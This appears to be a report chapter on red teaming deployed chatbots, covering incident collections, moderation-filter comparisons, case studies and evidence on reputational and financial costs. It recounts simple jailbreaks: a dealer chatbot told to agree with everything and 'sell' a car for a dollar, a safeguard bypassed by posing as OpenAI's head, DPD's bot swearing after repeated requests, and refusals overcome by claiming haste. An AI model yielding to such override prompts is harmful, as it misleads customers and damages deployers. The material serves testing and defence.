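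A randomised trial would avoid these problems but would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of applications have a recorded incident in their first year and red teaming halves that proportion. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 applications in each group. They would need far fewer if they measured something more common than incidents. For example, a software company that supplies customer assistants to several hundred businesses could red-team half of the assistants before launch and the rest a few months later, then compare how often reviewers find unsafe answers in random samples of live conversations.

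## Recorded failures of deployed applications

Past incidents show what a red team would have needed to look for. Customers, journalists and researchers have recorded hundreds of failures in products already in use. Unlike failures in a contest, these could harm the organisations that deployed the products. The records are incomplete because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed and made public.

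### The RealHarm collection

For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from social media, news sites and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They kept incidents that involved an application that exchanges text with users, could harm the deployer, and were supported by credible evidence that included much or all of the conversation. They then recorded the main harm to the deployer, any change to the application and the cause of the failure for the 68 conversations that remained. The paper gives percentages, which can be converted to numbers of conversations.

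| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What was the main harm to the deployer? | Reputational damage, 87% (59 conversations); legal liability, 10% (7); financial loss, 3% (2) |
| What happened to the application? | No change, 69% (47); a patch, 19% (13); a shutdown, 12% (8) |
| What caused the failure? | A flaw in the model, 76% (52); intentional abuse, 15% (10); a technical flaw elsewhere, 9% (6) |

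The legal cases include one in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts. In one of the two financial cases, a factual mistake by Google's Bard contributed to a fall in Alphabet's share price.

The figure for reputational damage supports a common argument for red teaming less strongly than it seems to, because it can include failures that damaged nobody's reputation. Le Jeune and colleagues rated the severity of each failure separately from the kind of harm, and gave the lowest rating to failures with no immediate effect on the deployer's business or reputation. About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, and in many of these the deployer took the application offline. In more than two-thirds of all cases, the deployer made no change that became public.

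Publicity also affects which harms get into the collection. Suppose half of all failures embarrass the deployer and the other half only cost it money, and that 10% of the first group become public but only 1% of the second. About 91% of the public failures would then be embarrassing ones. The researchers acknowledge this bias and advise against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. They work for Giskard, which sells testing for AI applications and so benefits if deployers worry about failures. Giskard has published the conversations, so readers can check how the researchers classified them.

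### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate disruption

Le Jeune and colleagues sorted the failures into ten hazard categories, and one conversation could belong to several. The table gives an example of each category for the fictional bank's assistant.

| Hazard | What it could look like at the bank |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | The assistant invents a fee or a refund rule |
| Interaction disconnect | It answers a question about a lost card with information about mortgages |
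| Operational disruption | A user gets it to ignore its instructions and promise a refund |
| Unsettling interaction | It responds to a complaint with anger or declares its affection for the customer |
| Brand-damaging conduct | It mocks the bank or is sarcastic to a customer |
| Criminal conduct | It encourages a customer to lie on a loan application |
| Violence and toxicity | It abuses a customer or approves of violence |
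| Bias and discrimination | It is less helpful to customers with foreign names |
| Privacy violation | It discloses another customer's address |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | It overlooks signs that a customer in debt is thinking of suicide |

Misinformation and fabrication accounted for more than a third of the incidents. Interaction disconnect and operational disruption came next, at about a tenth each.

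If the 68 conversations were a random sample, the share of failures caused by intentional abuse would probably lie between 8% and 25%. If that range is roughly right, a bank whose testers only imitate fraudsters will miss most of the failures that deployers have suffered. Someone also has to ask the assistant routine questions about overdraft fees, in the words customers use, and compare the answers with the fee table.

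The 76% is not exactly the share of failures that arose in ordinary use, though. The researchers' three causes do not distinguish model flaws exposed by a customer's sincere question from those exposed by someone trying to make the company look foolish.

Le Jeune and colleagues also conclude that deliberate abuse, such as prompt injection, can do disproportionate harm. Disconnected answers usually did little damage, while a larger proportion of the operational disruptions had medium or high impact. Their conclusion rests on roughly seven conversations, and they give a high severity rating to failures that attract negative coverage in major international media. Journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot that swears than about one that misstates a fee. But that coverage is much of the harm for a company worried about its reputation, so the bank has good reason to test for both kinds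 of failure.

### Would filters have caught them?

To find out whether a good filter could make much of this testing unnecessary, Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems on the 68 conversations and on 68 corrected versions, in which they had replaced the application's bad answers with acceptable ones. An ideal system would flag all of the originals and none of the corrected versions. For comparison, they gave the same task to three general-purpose language models.

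| System | Failures caught (of 68) | Corrected versions wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| *GPT-4o* | 61 | 5 |
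| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 60 | 3 |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro* | 51 | 2 |

The counts are more useful than the paper's false positive rates, which divide false alarms by all alarms instead of by the 68 corrected conversations. LLM Guard, for example, flagged 35 of these 68 acceptable conversations, or 51%, but its published rate is 40%.

The poor results came from missing context. A filter without access to the bank's fee table cannot detect a wrong fee, and a general filter has no information about which promises a particular company allows its chatbot to make. Most of the systems also could not follow a whole conversation. The three language models did better partly because the researchers gave them the list of hazards and the full conversation. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in recognising acceptable answers, because it had written the first drafts of them.

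All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the bank should not choose a filter from this table, but it could repeat the method by running its current filter on a set of its own assistant's failures and corrected answers. False alarms matter as much as the failures the filter catches. At 10,000 conversations a day, a filter that wrongly flags 4% of acceptable ones would interrupt about 400 customers a day.

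### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known early failure predates today's large language models. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter, where anyone could see what it wrote. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours Tay was repeating users' racially and politically charged remarks, and then it began producing its own. Le Jeune and colleagues' collection includes an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it "was made up". Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

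In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay and said it had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested it, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and admitted "a critical oversight" in preparing for that attack.

Testers trying to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post something racist before launch would very likely have succeeded, since strangers managed it within a day, but the testers might not have found the particular weakness the attackers used. Microsoft expected Tay to improve through contact with more people, so the version that misbehaved may have differed from the one it tested. A small team also cannot easily imitate a hostile crowd. Microsoft could have dealt with these problems by releasing Tay to a few hundred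 people first and watching what happened.

### The car for a dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, when he noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how his screenshots spread from Mastodon to X and led other people to test the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with everything the customer said, then offered a dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, the chatbot replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies". Both outlets said the offer was not binding.

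The Decoder reports that the dealership added a new safeguard, but a user got past it by posing as the head of OpenAI. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot to several hundred dealers, then shut it down on the Watsonville site. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, had learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic. When Business Insider called the dealer, a salesperson knew little about the problem beyond that there had been some strange activity.

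An afternoon of red teaming would probably have found both failures. White used no trick, and any tester who asked for something unrelated to cars could have discovered that the chatbot did not keep to its subject. Bakke's method was so simple that a security tester would have tried it early. A retest might also have shown that the new safeguard didn't work, if the dealership had allowed time for one.

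Horwitz defended the chatbot, saying that most attempts to mislead it had failed, although people had kept trying for hours, and that normal shoppers do not behave like this. He also said it had never disclosed confidential information. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused silly requests. Horwitz may be right on every point, and the attack success rate may have been low, but a single success was enough to embarrass the dealer.

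### DPD and the missing parcel

A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the chatbot of the delivery company DPD about a missing parcel. According to Barrhead News, he told reporters that it could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a person or give him a phone number. Frustrated, he tried to find out what it could do. It wrote a poem about a useless chatbot called DPD, described the company as "the worst delivery firm in the world" and swore after first declining to.

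Beauchamp posted the screenshots on X, where one post received 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot seemed to be working again within days, though it is unclear whether that included the AI part.

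If DPD's explanation is correct, a red team that tested the chatbot before its original launch could not have found this fault. Regression tests after the update could have found it if they had included requests to swear and to criticise the company. The tests could have been simple. Judging by the screenshots that Futurism's *Employee of the Month* describes, the chatbot first refused to swear but did so after two further requests.

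Beauchamp became a difficult user because DPD's application had failed at its ordinary job of helping a customer, and the swearing that made the news followed from that. A tester who played someone with a lost parcel would have met the same failure, and DPD could then have given customers a way to reach a person.

DPD's chatbot also appears in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), classifies the event as an incident because it harmed the company's reputation. Totals from databases like this one can therefore include both reputational harm to companies and physical or financial harm to users.

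### Woolworths' assistant and its mother

In early 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its AI assistant, Olive, had begun talking about its "mother". Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, discusses the case in *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026). A company spokesperson's comments suggest that these remarks came from scripts written years earlier rather than from the language model, the red teamer's usual target. Customer input that looked like a date of birth probably triggered a "fun fact". Woolworths removed the script, citing customer feedback.

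Further testing showed that Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items. When Gal himself asked what a product cost, it told him whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees. He suggests that the assistant may have been poorly connected to current prices, which is plausible, but he reports no confirmation from the company.

A red team might have missed the remarks about the mother, because testers would have had to type a date of birth. Customers naturally do this when an assistant asks them to identify themselves, but it is not an obvious attack. Testers would have had a better chance of finding the remarks if they had received the old scripts along with the model's instructions. Checking for wrong prices would have taken much less work, since a functional test could have compared a few hundred answers with the price database every morning. Wrong prices could also do more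 harm than an odd remark about a mother, because many people use prices to plan a household budget.

In January 2025, the chatbot of Virgin Money, a British bank, told off a customer for typing the word "virgin", and the bank apologised (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). A safeguard against rude language may have caused the failure. Any tester could have found it by writing to the chatbot as a customer and mentioning the bank by name.

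### A public test of voting information

Outsiders can also look for failures in a product without waiting for one to go viral. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and asked about 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

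*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained outdated or inaccurate facts. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers to voting questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In Spanish, 32% of the answers to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

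McQue (2026) reported the results for National Public Radio (NPR), the US public broadcaster, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran a small test that was closer to red teaming. Its journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, and only Gemini refused all three voters. Telling a chatbot that the user was in a hurry overcame most of the refusals.

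The companies' replies, which Bot Mutiny also summarises, varied in substance:

- OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.
- Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the non-profit had done part of its research through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. It also said that it had recently updated Claude's standing instructions on its own website to improve responses to requests for voting advice.
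- Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers to questions about elections.
- Meta, whose chatbot was only in NPR's test, pointed to its spending of more than $30 billion on safety and security over a decade.
- SpaceX, which offers the chatbot Grok, did not respond.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable for NPR's test, where journalists pressed the chatbots for names, but it does not explain the errors about voting logistics. Those questions came from common searches, and nobody was trying to elicit a wrong date.

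Anthropic's objection is more serious. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) explains that companies typically offer the same model as a consumer product and through an API, with fewer layers of protection around the API version. Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) noted the same problem with an earlier test of election answers, which also used APIs and did not exactly represent what consumers saw. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, but this was an internal comparison. The one-in-three figure is therefore better evidence about the API version of Claude than about the version most voters use. The API figure may be more useful to a deployer than a consumer figure would be, since a company that builds its own assistant usually uses the API and has to add safeguards itself.

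Anthropic also said that users asked Claude who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations during one week of September. This suggests that NPR's result applies to a small share of conversations, though such requests may have become more common as the election approached, and the figure does not cover questions about deadlines or polling places.

Other tests make it unlikely that the main result was due to one particular set of questions. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post collected more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often relied on websites that contained false information and appeared to be partly AI-generated. A developer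 could therefore test a model thoroughly and still see it give wrong answers a month later because someone had published an inaccurate web page in the meantime.

Anyone with patience and a list of official deadlines can find the wrong dates without adversarial skill, but getting past a refusal to recommend candidates takes some persistence. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, combined the two approaches in a test of six models. The test used 15 generic questions about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial prompts per state about past controversies or disputed claims. It also checked whether the answers got worse in Spanish. The fictional bank could adapt this plan by asking its assistant common questions about fees and lost cards in English and Polish every week, and having its red team add new attacks whenever the assistant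 changes.

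## The reputational cost: share prices, company filings and consumer experiments

Most of the companies whose chatbots failed in public were embarrassed, but few reported a financial loss. Le Jeune and colleagues classed reputational damage as the main harm to the deployer in 87% of their incidents, but a damaged reputation costs a company money only if people treat it differently as a result. That loss is hard to observe because a bank, for example, can count the customers who close their accounts but not the people who would have opened one had they not seen a screenshot of its assistant. Researchers have therefore looked for the cost in share prices, companies' warnings to investors and experiments on consumers.

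### Measuring a loss from a share price

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If news of a failure makes them expect fewer customers or more lawsuits, the price should fall soon afterwards. Prices also move every day for other reasons, so an event study estimates how the price would have moved without the news and attributes the difference to the news.

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), of the economics consultancy Brattle Group, describe the usual steps in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. The researcher takes a period before the event and measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and often with its industry too. Applying that relationship to the market's movement on the day of the event gives a predicted return. The abnormal return is the difference:

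abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *b* is the share's sensitivity to the market and *a*, usually close to zero, is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Suppose a share with a sensitivity of 1.2 falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. The predicted return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%.

Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can react late. A longer period captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, the total will vary by about 2.6 points over three days and 5 points over eleven. For a company worth $10 billion, a three-day loss would have to exceed about 5%, or $500 million, to stand out from this variation, so an event study could not detect a loss of $5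 million.

Averaging over many events reduces the noise. With 120 independent events of this kind, an average fall of about 0.5% would stand out.

The prediction can also go wrong if the news affects other companies. In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and the shares of its rival AMD rose. An industry index that includes AMD would be too high, so Intel's abnormal return would look worse than it should. But if the failure of a bank's assistant led investors to sell the shares of other banks with similar assistants, the index would fall too, and the study would understate the bank's loss. Johannesson and colleagues think this problem is growing because news about AI now often moves the shares of many companies at once.

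### Share prices after AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Smaller companies lost a larger share of their value, as one would expect if a failure costs large and small companies similar sums. Recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones.

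Among the kinds of failure, inaccuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness problems. If the same order holds for chatbots, the bank's testers should spend at least as much time checking for misstated fees as for offensive language.

An event study can include only failures that became public, so its average effect is a poor guide to the effect of a typical failure. A bank using that average to estimate the cost of an unsafe output has to multiply it by the probability that the output becomes public.

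Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a much larger figure in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* The five US banks and financial companies they studied had an average short-term abnormal loss of 21.04%. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than companies without them.

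Five companies are too few to support the 21% figure, which would be alarming for the fictional bank if it were reliable. One large loss can dominate such a small average. If four companies lost 4% each and the fifth lost 89%, the average would be 21%. Even without an extreme case, if the five losses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 46% to a gain of about 4%.

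The comparison with other companies has another weakness. A company in financial trouble may spend less on testing or take more risks with new technology, so the incidents might result from the trouble rather than cause it.

### Alphabet and the Bard advertisement

People often cite Bard, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT, to show that a chatbot's mistake can be expensive. On 8 February 2023, Reuters reported that in an advertisement, Bard had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

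The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1.1% that day. If Alphabet's sensitivity to the market was 1.1, its abnormal return was about −6.5%. That is a very large fall for such a company, and it is reasonable to think the error contributed to it.

It is much harder to say how much of the fall in the share price was due to the mistake. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and Google's own event on 8 February disappointed many observers. Investors were already asking whether Google would lose its lead in search, and the mistake gave them a reason to think it might. An event study cannot separate the effects of these pieces of news on one day's share price.

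Few deployers are in Alphabet's position, because Bard's answers were evidence about Alphabet's ability to compete in its main business. If the bank's assistant made the same mistake about telescopes, investors would have no reason to expect lower profits from the bank's mortgages. Bard's error was also a false statement in an advertisement, and fact-checking before publication could have caught it without a red team.

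### A warning from research on cyber incidents

Researchers have studied the effect of cyber incidents on share prices for more than twenty years, and most have concluded that such incidents reduce a company's value. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues tested that conclusion on 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was between −0.7% and −0.9%, depending on the method, which is close to earlier estimates. Every version of the result was statistically significant at the 10% level by the usual calculation.

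The researchers then corrected for two problems. Share prices vary more around an incident than in the quieter period used to estimate normal variation. The companies also resemble each other, and many are in technology, so their unexplained returns tend to move together. A hundred incidents at similar companies therefore contain less independent information than a hundred at unrelated ones. For *n* companies whose unexplained returns have an average correlation *r*, the second correction multiplies the standard error by

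√[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

In a part of the data with 48 companies, the average correlation was only 0.012, but that is enough to increase the standard error by about 25%. After both corrections, the best estimate was still a loss of about 0.8%, but none of the average losses was statistically significant, so the data could no longer rule out an average loss of zero.

AI failures could have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because they are concentrated in a few large technology companies whose share prices respond to much of the same news. A study that treats every incident as independent will make its estimate of the average loss look more certain than it is.

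Data breaches were a partial exception in the cyber study. They reduced a company's value by an average of 1.2% to 1.3%, significant at the 5% or 10% level depending on the method. Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven categories of incident, so one could easily have passed a 10% test by chance. But a 2003 study they cite also found a clear loss only when outsiders had gained access to confidential data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This gives the bank some reason to worry more about an assistant that discloses a customer's transactions than about one that swears.

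The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, while the median was $105 million. A few breaches at very large companies account for most of the total, so a smaller company that budgets for the average will greatly overestimate its own risk.

Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 under European data protection law, which they classed as penalties for breaking ethical principles of AI. Most share prices did not move detectably, and only three fines were followed by a significant fall. The researchers conclude that some companies treat a fine as a price worth paying.

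Investors may have reacted to the other 28 fines without the study detecting it, because it added up returns over eleven days and some of the shares were very volatile. For one of Meta's fines, the reported figures imply that only a fall of more than about 27% would have counted as significant. The three significant results are also doubtful. One concerns a fine on Google dated 11 March 2020, when the pandemic was causing share prices to collapse around the world. None of the fines was for something a chatbot said, so the study is only indirect evidence about unsafe outputs.

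### Whether investors charge for the risk

A risk might cost a company money even if nothing goes wrong. Investors who consider its shares risky may demand a higher average return, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Economists call such a risk "priced".

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of four kinds of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social or environmental harm. It then estimated how sensitive each share was to unexpected changes in each measure. Only sensitivity to misinformation news was reliably related to returns. The most sensitive shares earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other known influences on returns.

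The misinformation measure has a misleading label. It comes from a single group of articles about elections, politics, regulation and online platforms, and its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and a White House order on AI. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy has become clearer. The result therefore concerns government policy, and it provides little evidence of what it costs a company when its own chatbot invents a refund rule. Her method produced no usable measure of news about system failures, so it did not test the risk closest to a red team's work.

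There is also a theoretical reason why investors may demand no extra return for the risk of a chatbot failure. Someone who owns shares in 200 companies loses little when one of them has such a failure, and different companies' losses mostly happen at different times. A failure could therefore cost the bank millions without affecting the return such an investor requires.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found signs that investors care about how well companies manage such risks. They looked at share prices after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, excluding technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI. They used each company's existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) score to measure how well it managed social risks. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the lowest scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared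 with about 1.0% for the fifth with the highest.

The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it was concentrated in the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security. The cost of insuring against a severe fall in the share price also rose more for companies with poor social scores. Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for these companies. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors had become more worried about rare disasters. They found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive.

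The evidence concerns fear of incidents and includes no actual incidents. ESG scores also do not show whether a company tests its AI systems or even has a chatbot. Companies with low scores may differ from the others in ways that mattered to investors in December 2022.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the explanation. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought AI-exposed companies with low scores and bet against those with high scores gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang regard this as payment for bearing the risk. But if a company's profits are steady, its share price falls by roughly 4% when investors raise the yearly return they require from 8% to 8.3%. An increase that small could explain only a little of a 55% gain in two years.

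### What companies tell their investors

Companies' own warnings are another possible source of evidence, because executives presumably know more than outsiders about what a chatbot failure would cost them. US law requires listed companies to describe their most important risks in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator.

AI has become a common subject of these warnings. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023 (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*). Reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

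The reputational warnings cover more than unsafe outputs. In their filings, 45 companies warned that an AI project might disappoint or prove hard to integrate. Another 42, or about 8% of the index, mentioned failures of consumer-facing AI, such as errors, inappropriate responses or breakdowns in service. The concerns of this second group are the closest to a red team's.

The increase extends beyond the largest companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% by 2024, with an average of 2.7 different sentences on the subject per company. Many of the passages were generic or lacked detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. About a quarter of all companies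 mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

A generic warning is weak evidence because it takes almost no effort to write and may protect the company later. If the share price falls after an AI failure, shareholders may sue, claiming that the company hid the danger. A lawyer will therefore advise including a warning about AI whether the danger is large or small, and once most competitors have one, leaving it out looks careless. The rise from 12% to 72% shows that companies and their lawyers have noticed AI, but it doesn't show that the expected loss rose sixfold.

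Cybersecurity warnings went through a similar change. Early studies found that companies that warned of security risks were more likely to be breached later. This connection weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

### Which incidents reach the filings

If AI incidents were often expensive, companies would have to report many of them. For *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) read what 21 US-listed companies filed in the twelve months after each of 307 incidents involving them in the AI Incident Database. The companies identified the incident itself in only four cases and reported a legal consequence in three more. In 278 of the other cases, they disclosed AI risks in general terms, but these disclosures matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

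The few companies that reported costs reported large ones. Zillow, a property company that had used software to price the homes it bought, reported an impact of about $304 million. General Motors reported a cost of about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business. Neither loss came from a chatbot's output. A failure may have to be this large before a big company describes it to investors.

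A company has to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A $5 million loss would be trivial for Alphabet, so a chatbot failure could cost it that much without appearing in its filings, even though the same loss would ruin a small deployer. But if chatbot failures regularly cost large companies hundreds of millions of dollars, more of them should have appeared in filings.

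A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), looked at kinds of risk instead of individual events. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings the companies involved made before and after them. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk beforehand or in its next report. This method favours the companies, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI counted as disclosing the risk of a specific inaccurate answer.

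Companies had disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information or to democratic processes. The share of all incidents that no filing covered fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the share for harms to society has hardly changed.

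Companies that only deployed a system were also less likely to have warned of the relevant risk in advance than those that provided it (24% of cases, compared with 58%). Deployers may rely on broad warnings about defective products, which can leave out how an AI system differs from other software. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose the risk that people would rely on their chatbots in unsafe ways.

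Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. An undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept quiet about the cost. The researchers think the first explanation fits better, because companies disclose more about privacy and discrimination. The victims of those harms are identifiable people who can complain or sue, while a voter who believes a false claim from a chatbot rarely has a case against anyone.

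Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the risk. The companies that disclose may also be larger, with share prices that move less after any single failure.

### How customers react

Most organisations that deploy language models have no share price, and for those that do, the damage still begins with customers. Experiments can isolate customers' reactions better than market data, because researchers can show people the same failure and change one detail at a time.

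*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) is the best-known work on how people judge brands after an algorithm's mistake. In eight experiments, participants learned that a brand's mistake had caused harm, and were told that either a person or an algorithm had made it. They judged the brand less harshly when it was an algorithm, because they saw an algorithm as having less of a mind than a person and so as less responsible for the harm.

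This suggests that a deployer's reputation may be more resilient than the headlines imply. But consumers reacted more negatively when the algorithm had human features, learned from data, performed a task that called for judgement or interacted with the customer. A language model with a friendly name that talks to people about their debts meets all of these conditions, so the bank can't assume that customers will forgive its assistant as easily as a faulty spreadsheet.

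The experiments also tested what a company might say afterwards. Participants reacted better to a brand that said technology would supervise the algorithm in future than to one that said people would. If real customers feel the same way, a company that cares mainly about its reputation could choose the fix that reassures them most, even if another would work better.

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots in *Blame the Bot*, using a telecommunications company's customer conversations and four experiments. A chatbot with human features left customers who were already angry less satisfied, less favourable towards the company and less inclined to buy from it again. It did not have this effect on customers who were not angry. The human features had raised expectations of what the chatbot could do, and angry customers reacted badly when it fell short.

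Angry customers are common because many people contact customer service when something has gone wrong. The bank therefore has good reason to have some testers play customers who have just discovered an unexpected charge, and to include the assistant's name and manner in the test.

Experiments measure attitudes and intentions better than behaviour. Someone who reads about an imaginary bank can easily decide never to use it, whereas a real customer would have to move a salary, a mortgage and direct debits. The experiments also compare mistakes by algorithms with mistakes by people. An algorithm's mistake may still harm a brand, even if a person's mistake would have harmed it more.

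The bank could learn more from its own records. Suppose a faulty update made the assistant give wrong answers about overdraft fees for one week. The bank could take the customers who asked about overdraft fees that week and those who asked the week before, and compare how many in each group complained or closed their accounts over the next six months. The two groups should be similar, because customers could not have known about the fault when they decided to ask. The comparison would leave out people who only read about the wrong answers.

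### When an exercise pays for itself

A deployer has to decide how much to spend on red teaming even though it has only a rough idea of what a failure would cost. A simple rule helps. Let *C* be the cost of the exercise, *L* the loss if the failure happens, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the probabilities of the failure without and with the exercise. The exercise pays for itself if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *C*.

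If an exercise costs $150,000 and the failure would cost $5 million, the exercise must reduce the probability of failure by at least 3 percentage points to cover its cost, for example from 10% to 7%. The bank can apply this rule without a precise forecast, because it only needs to judge whether a 3-point reduction is plausible. If the probability of failure was already 2%, even a perfect exercise would cost more than it saved.

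A red team reduces the probability of failure only if it finds the fault and the developers' repair works. Suppose the probability is 10%, the team has a 60% chance of finding the fault, and a repair works 70% of the time. The probability then falls by 10% × 0.6 × 0.7, or 4.2 percentage points, which is worth $210,000. That is more than the exercise costs, but if the repair costs another $100,000, the probability would have to fall by 5 points to cover the total of $250,000. The benefit also ends if a later update brings the fault back.

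The answer depends heavily on the estimated loss. The table shows how much a $150,000 exercise would have to achieve at a bank worth $10 billion, depending on which estimate its managers believed.

| Estimate of the loss | Loss | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A few lost customers and some staff time | $500,000 | 30 percentage points |
| The loss in the example above | $5 million | 3 percentage points |
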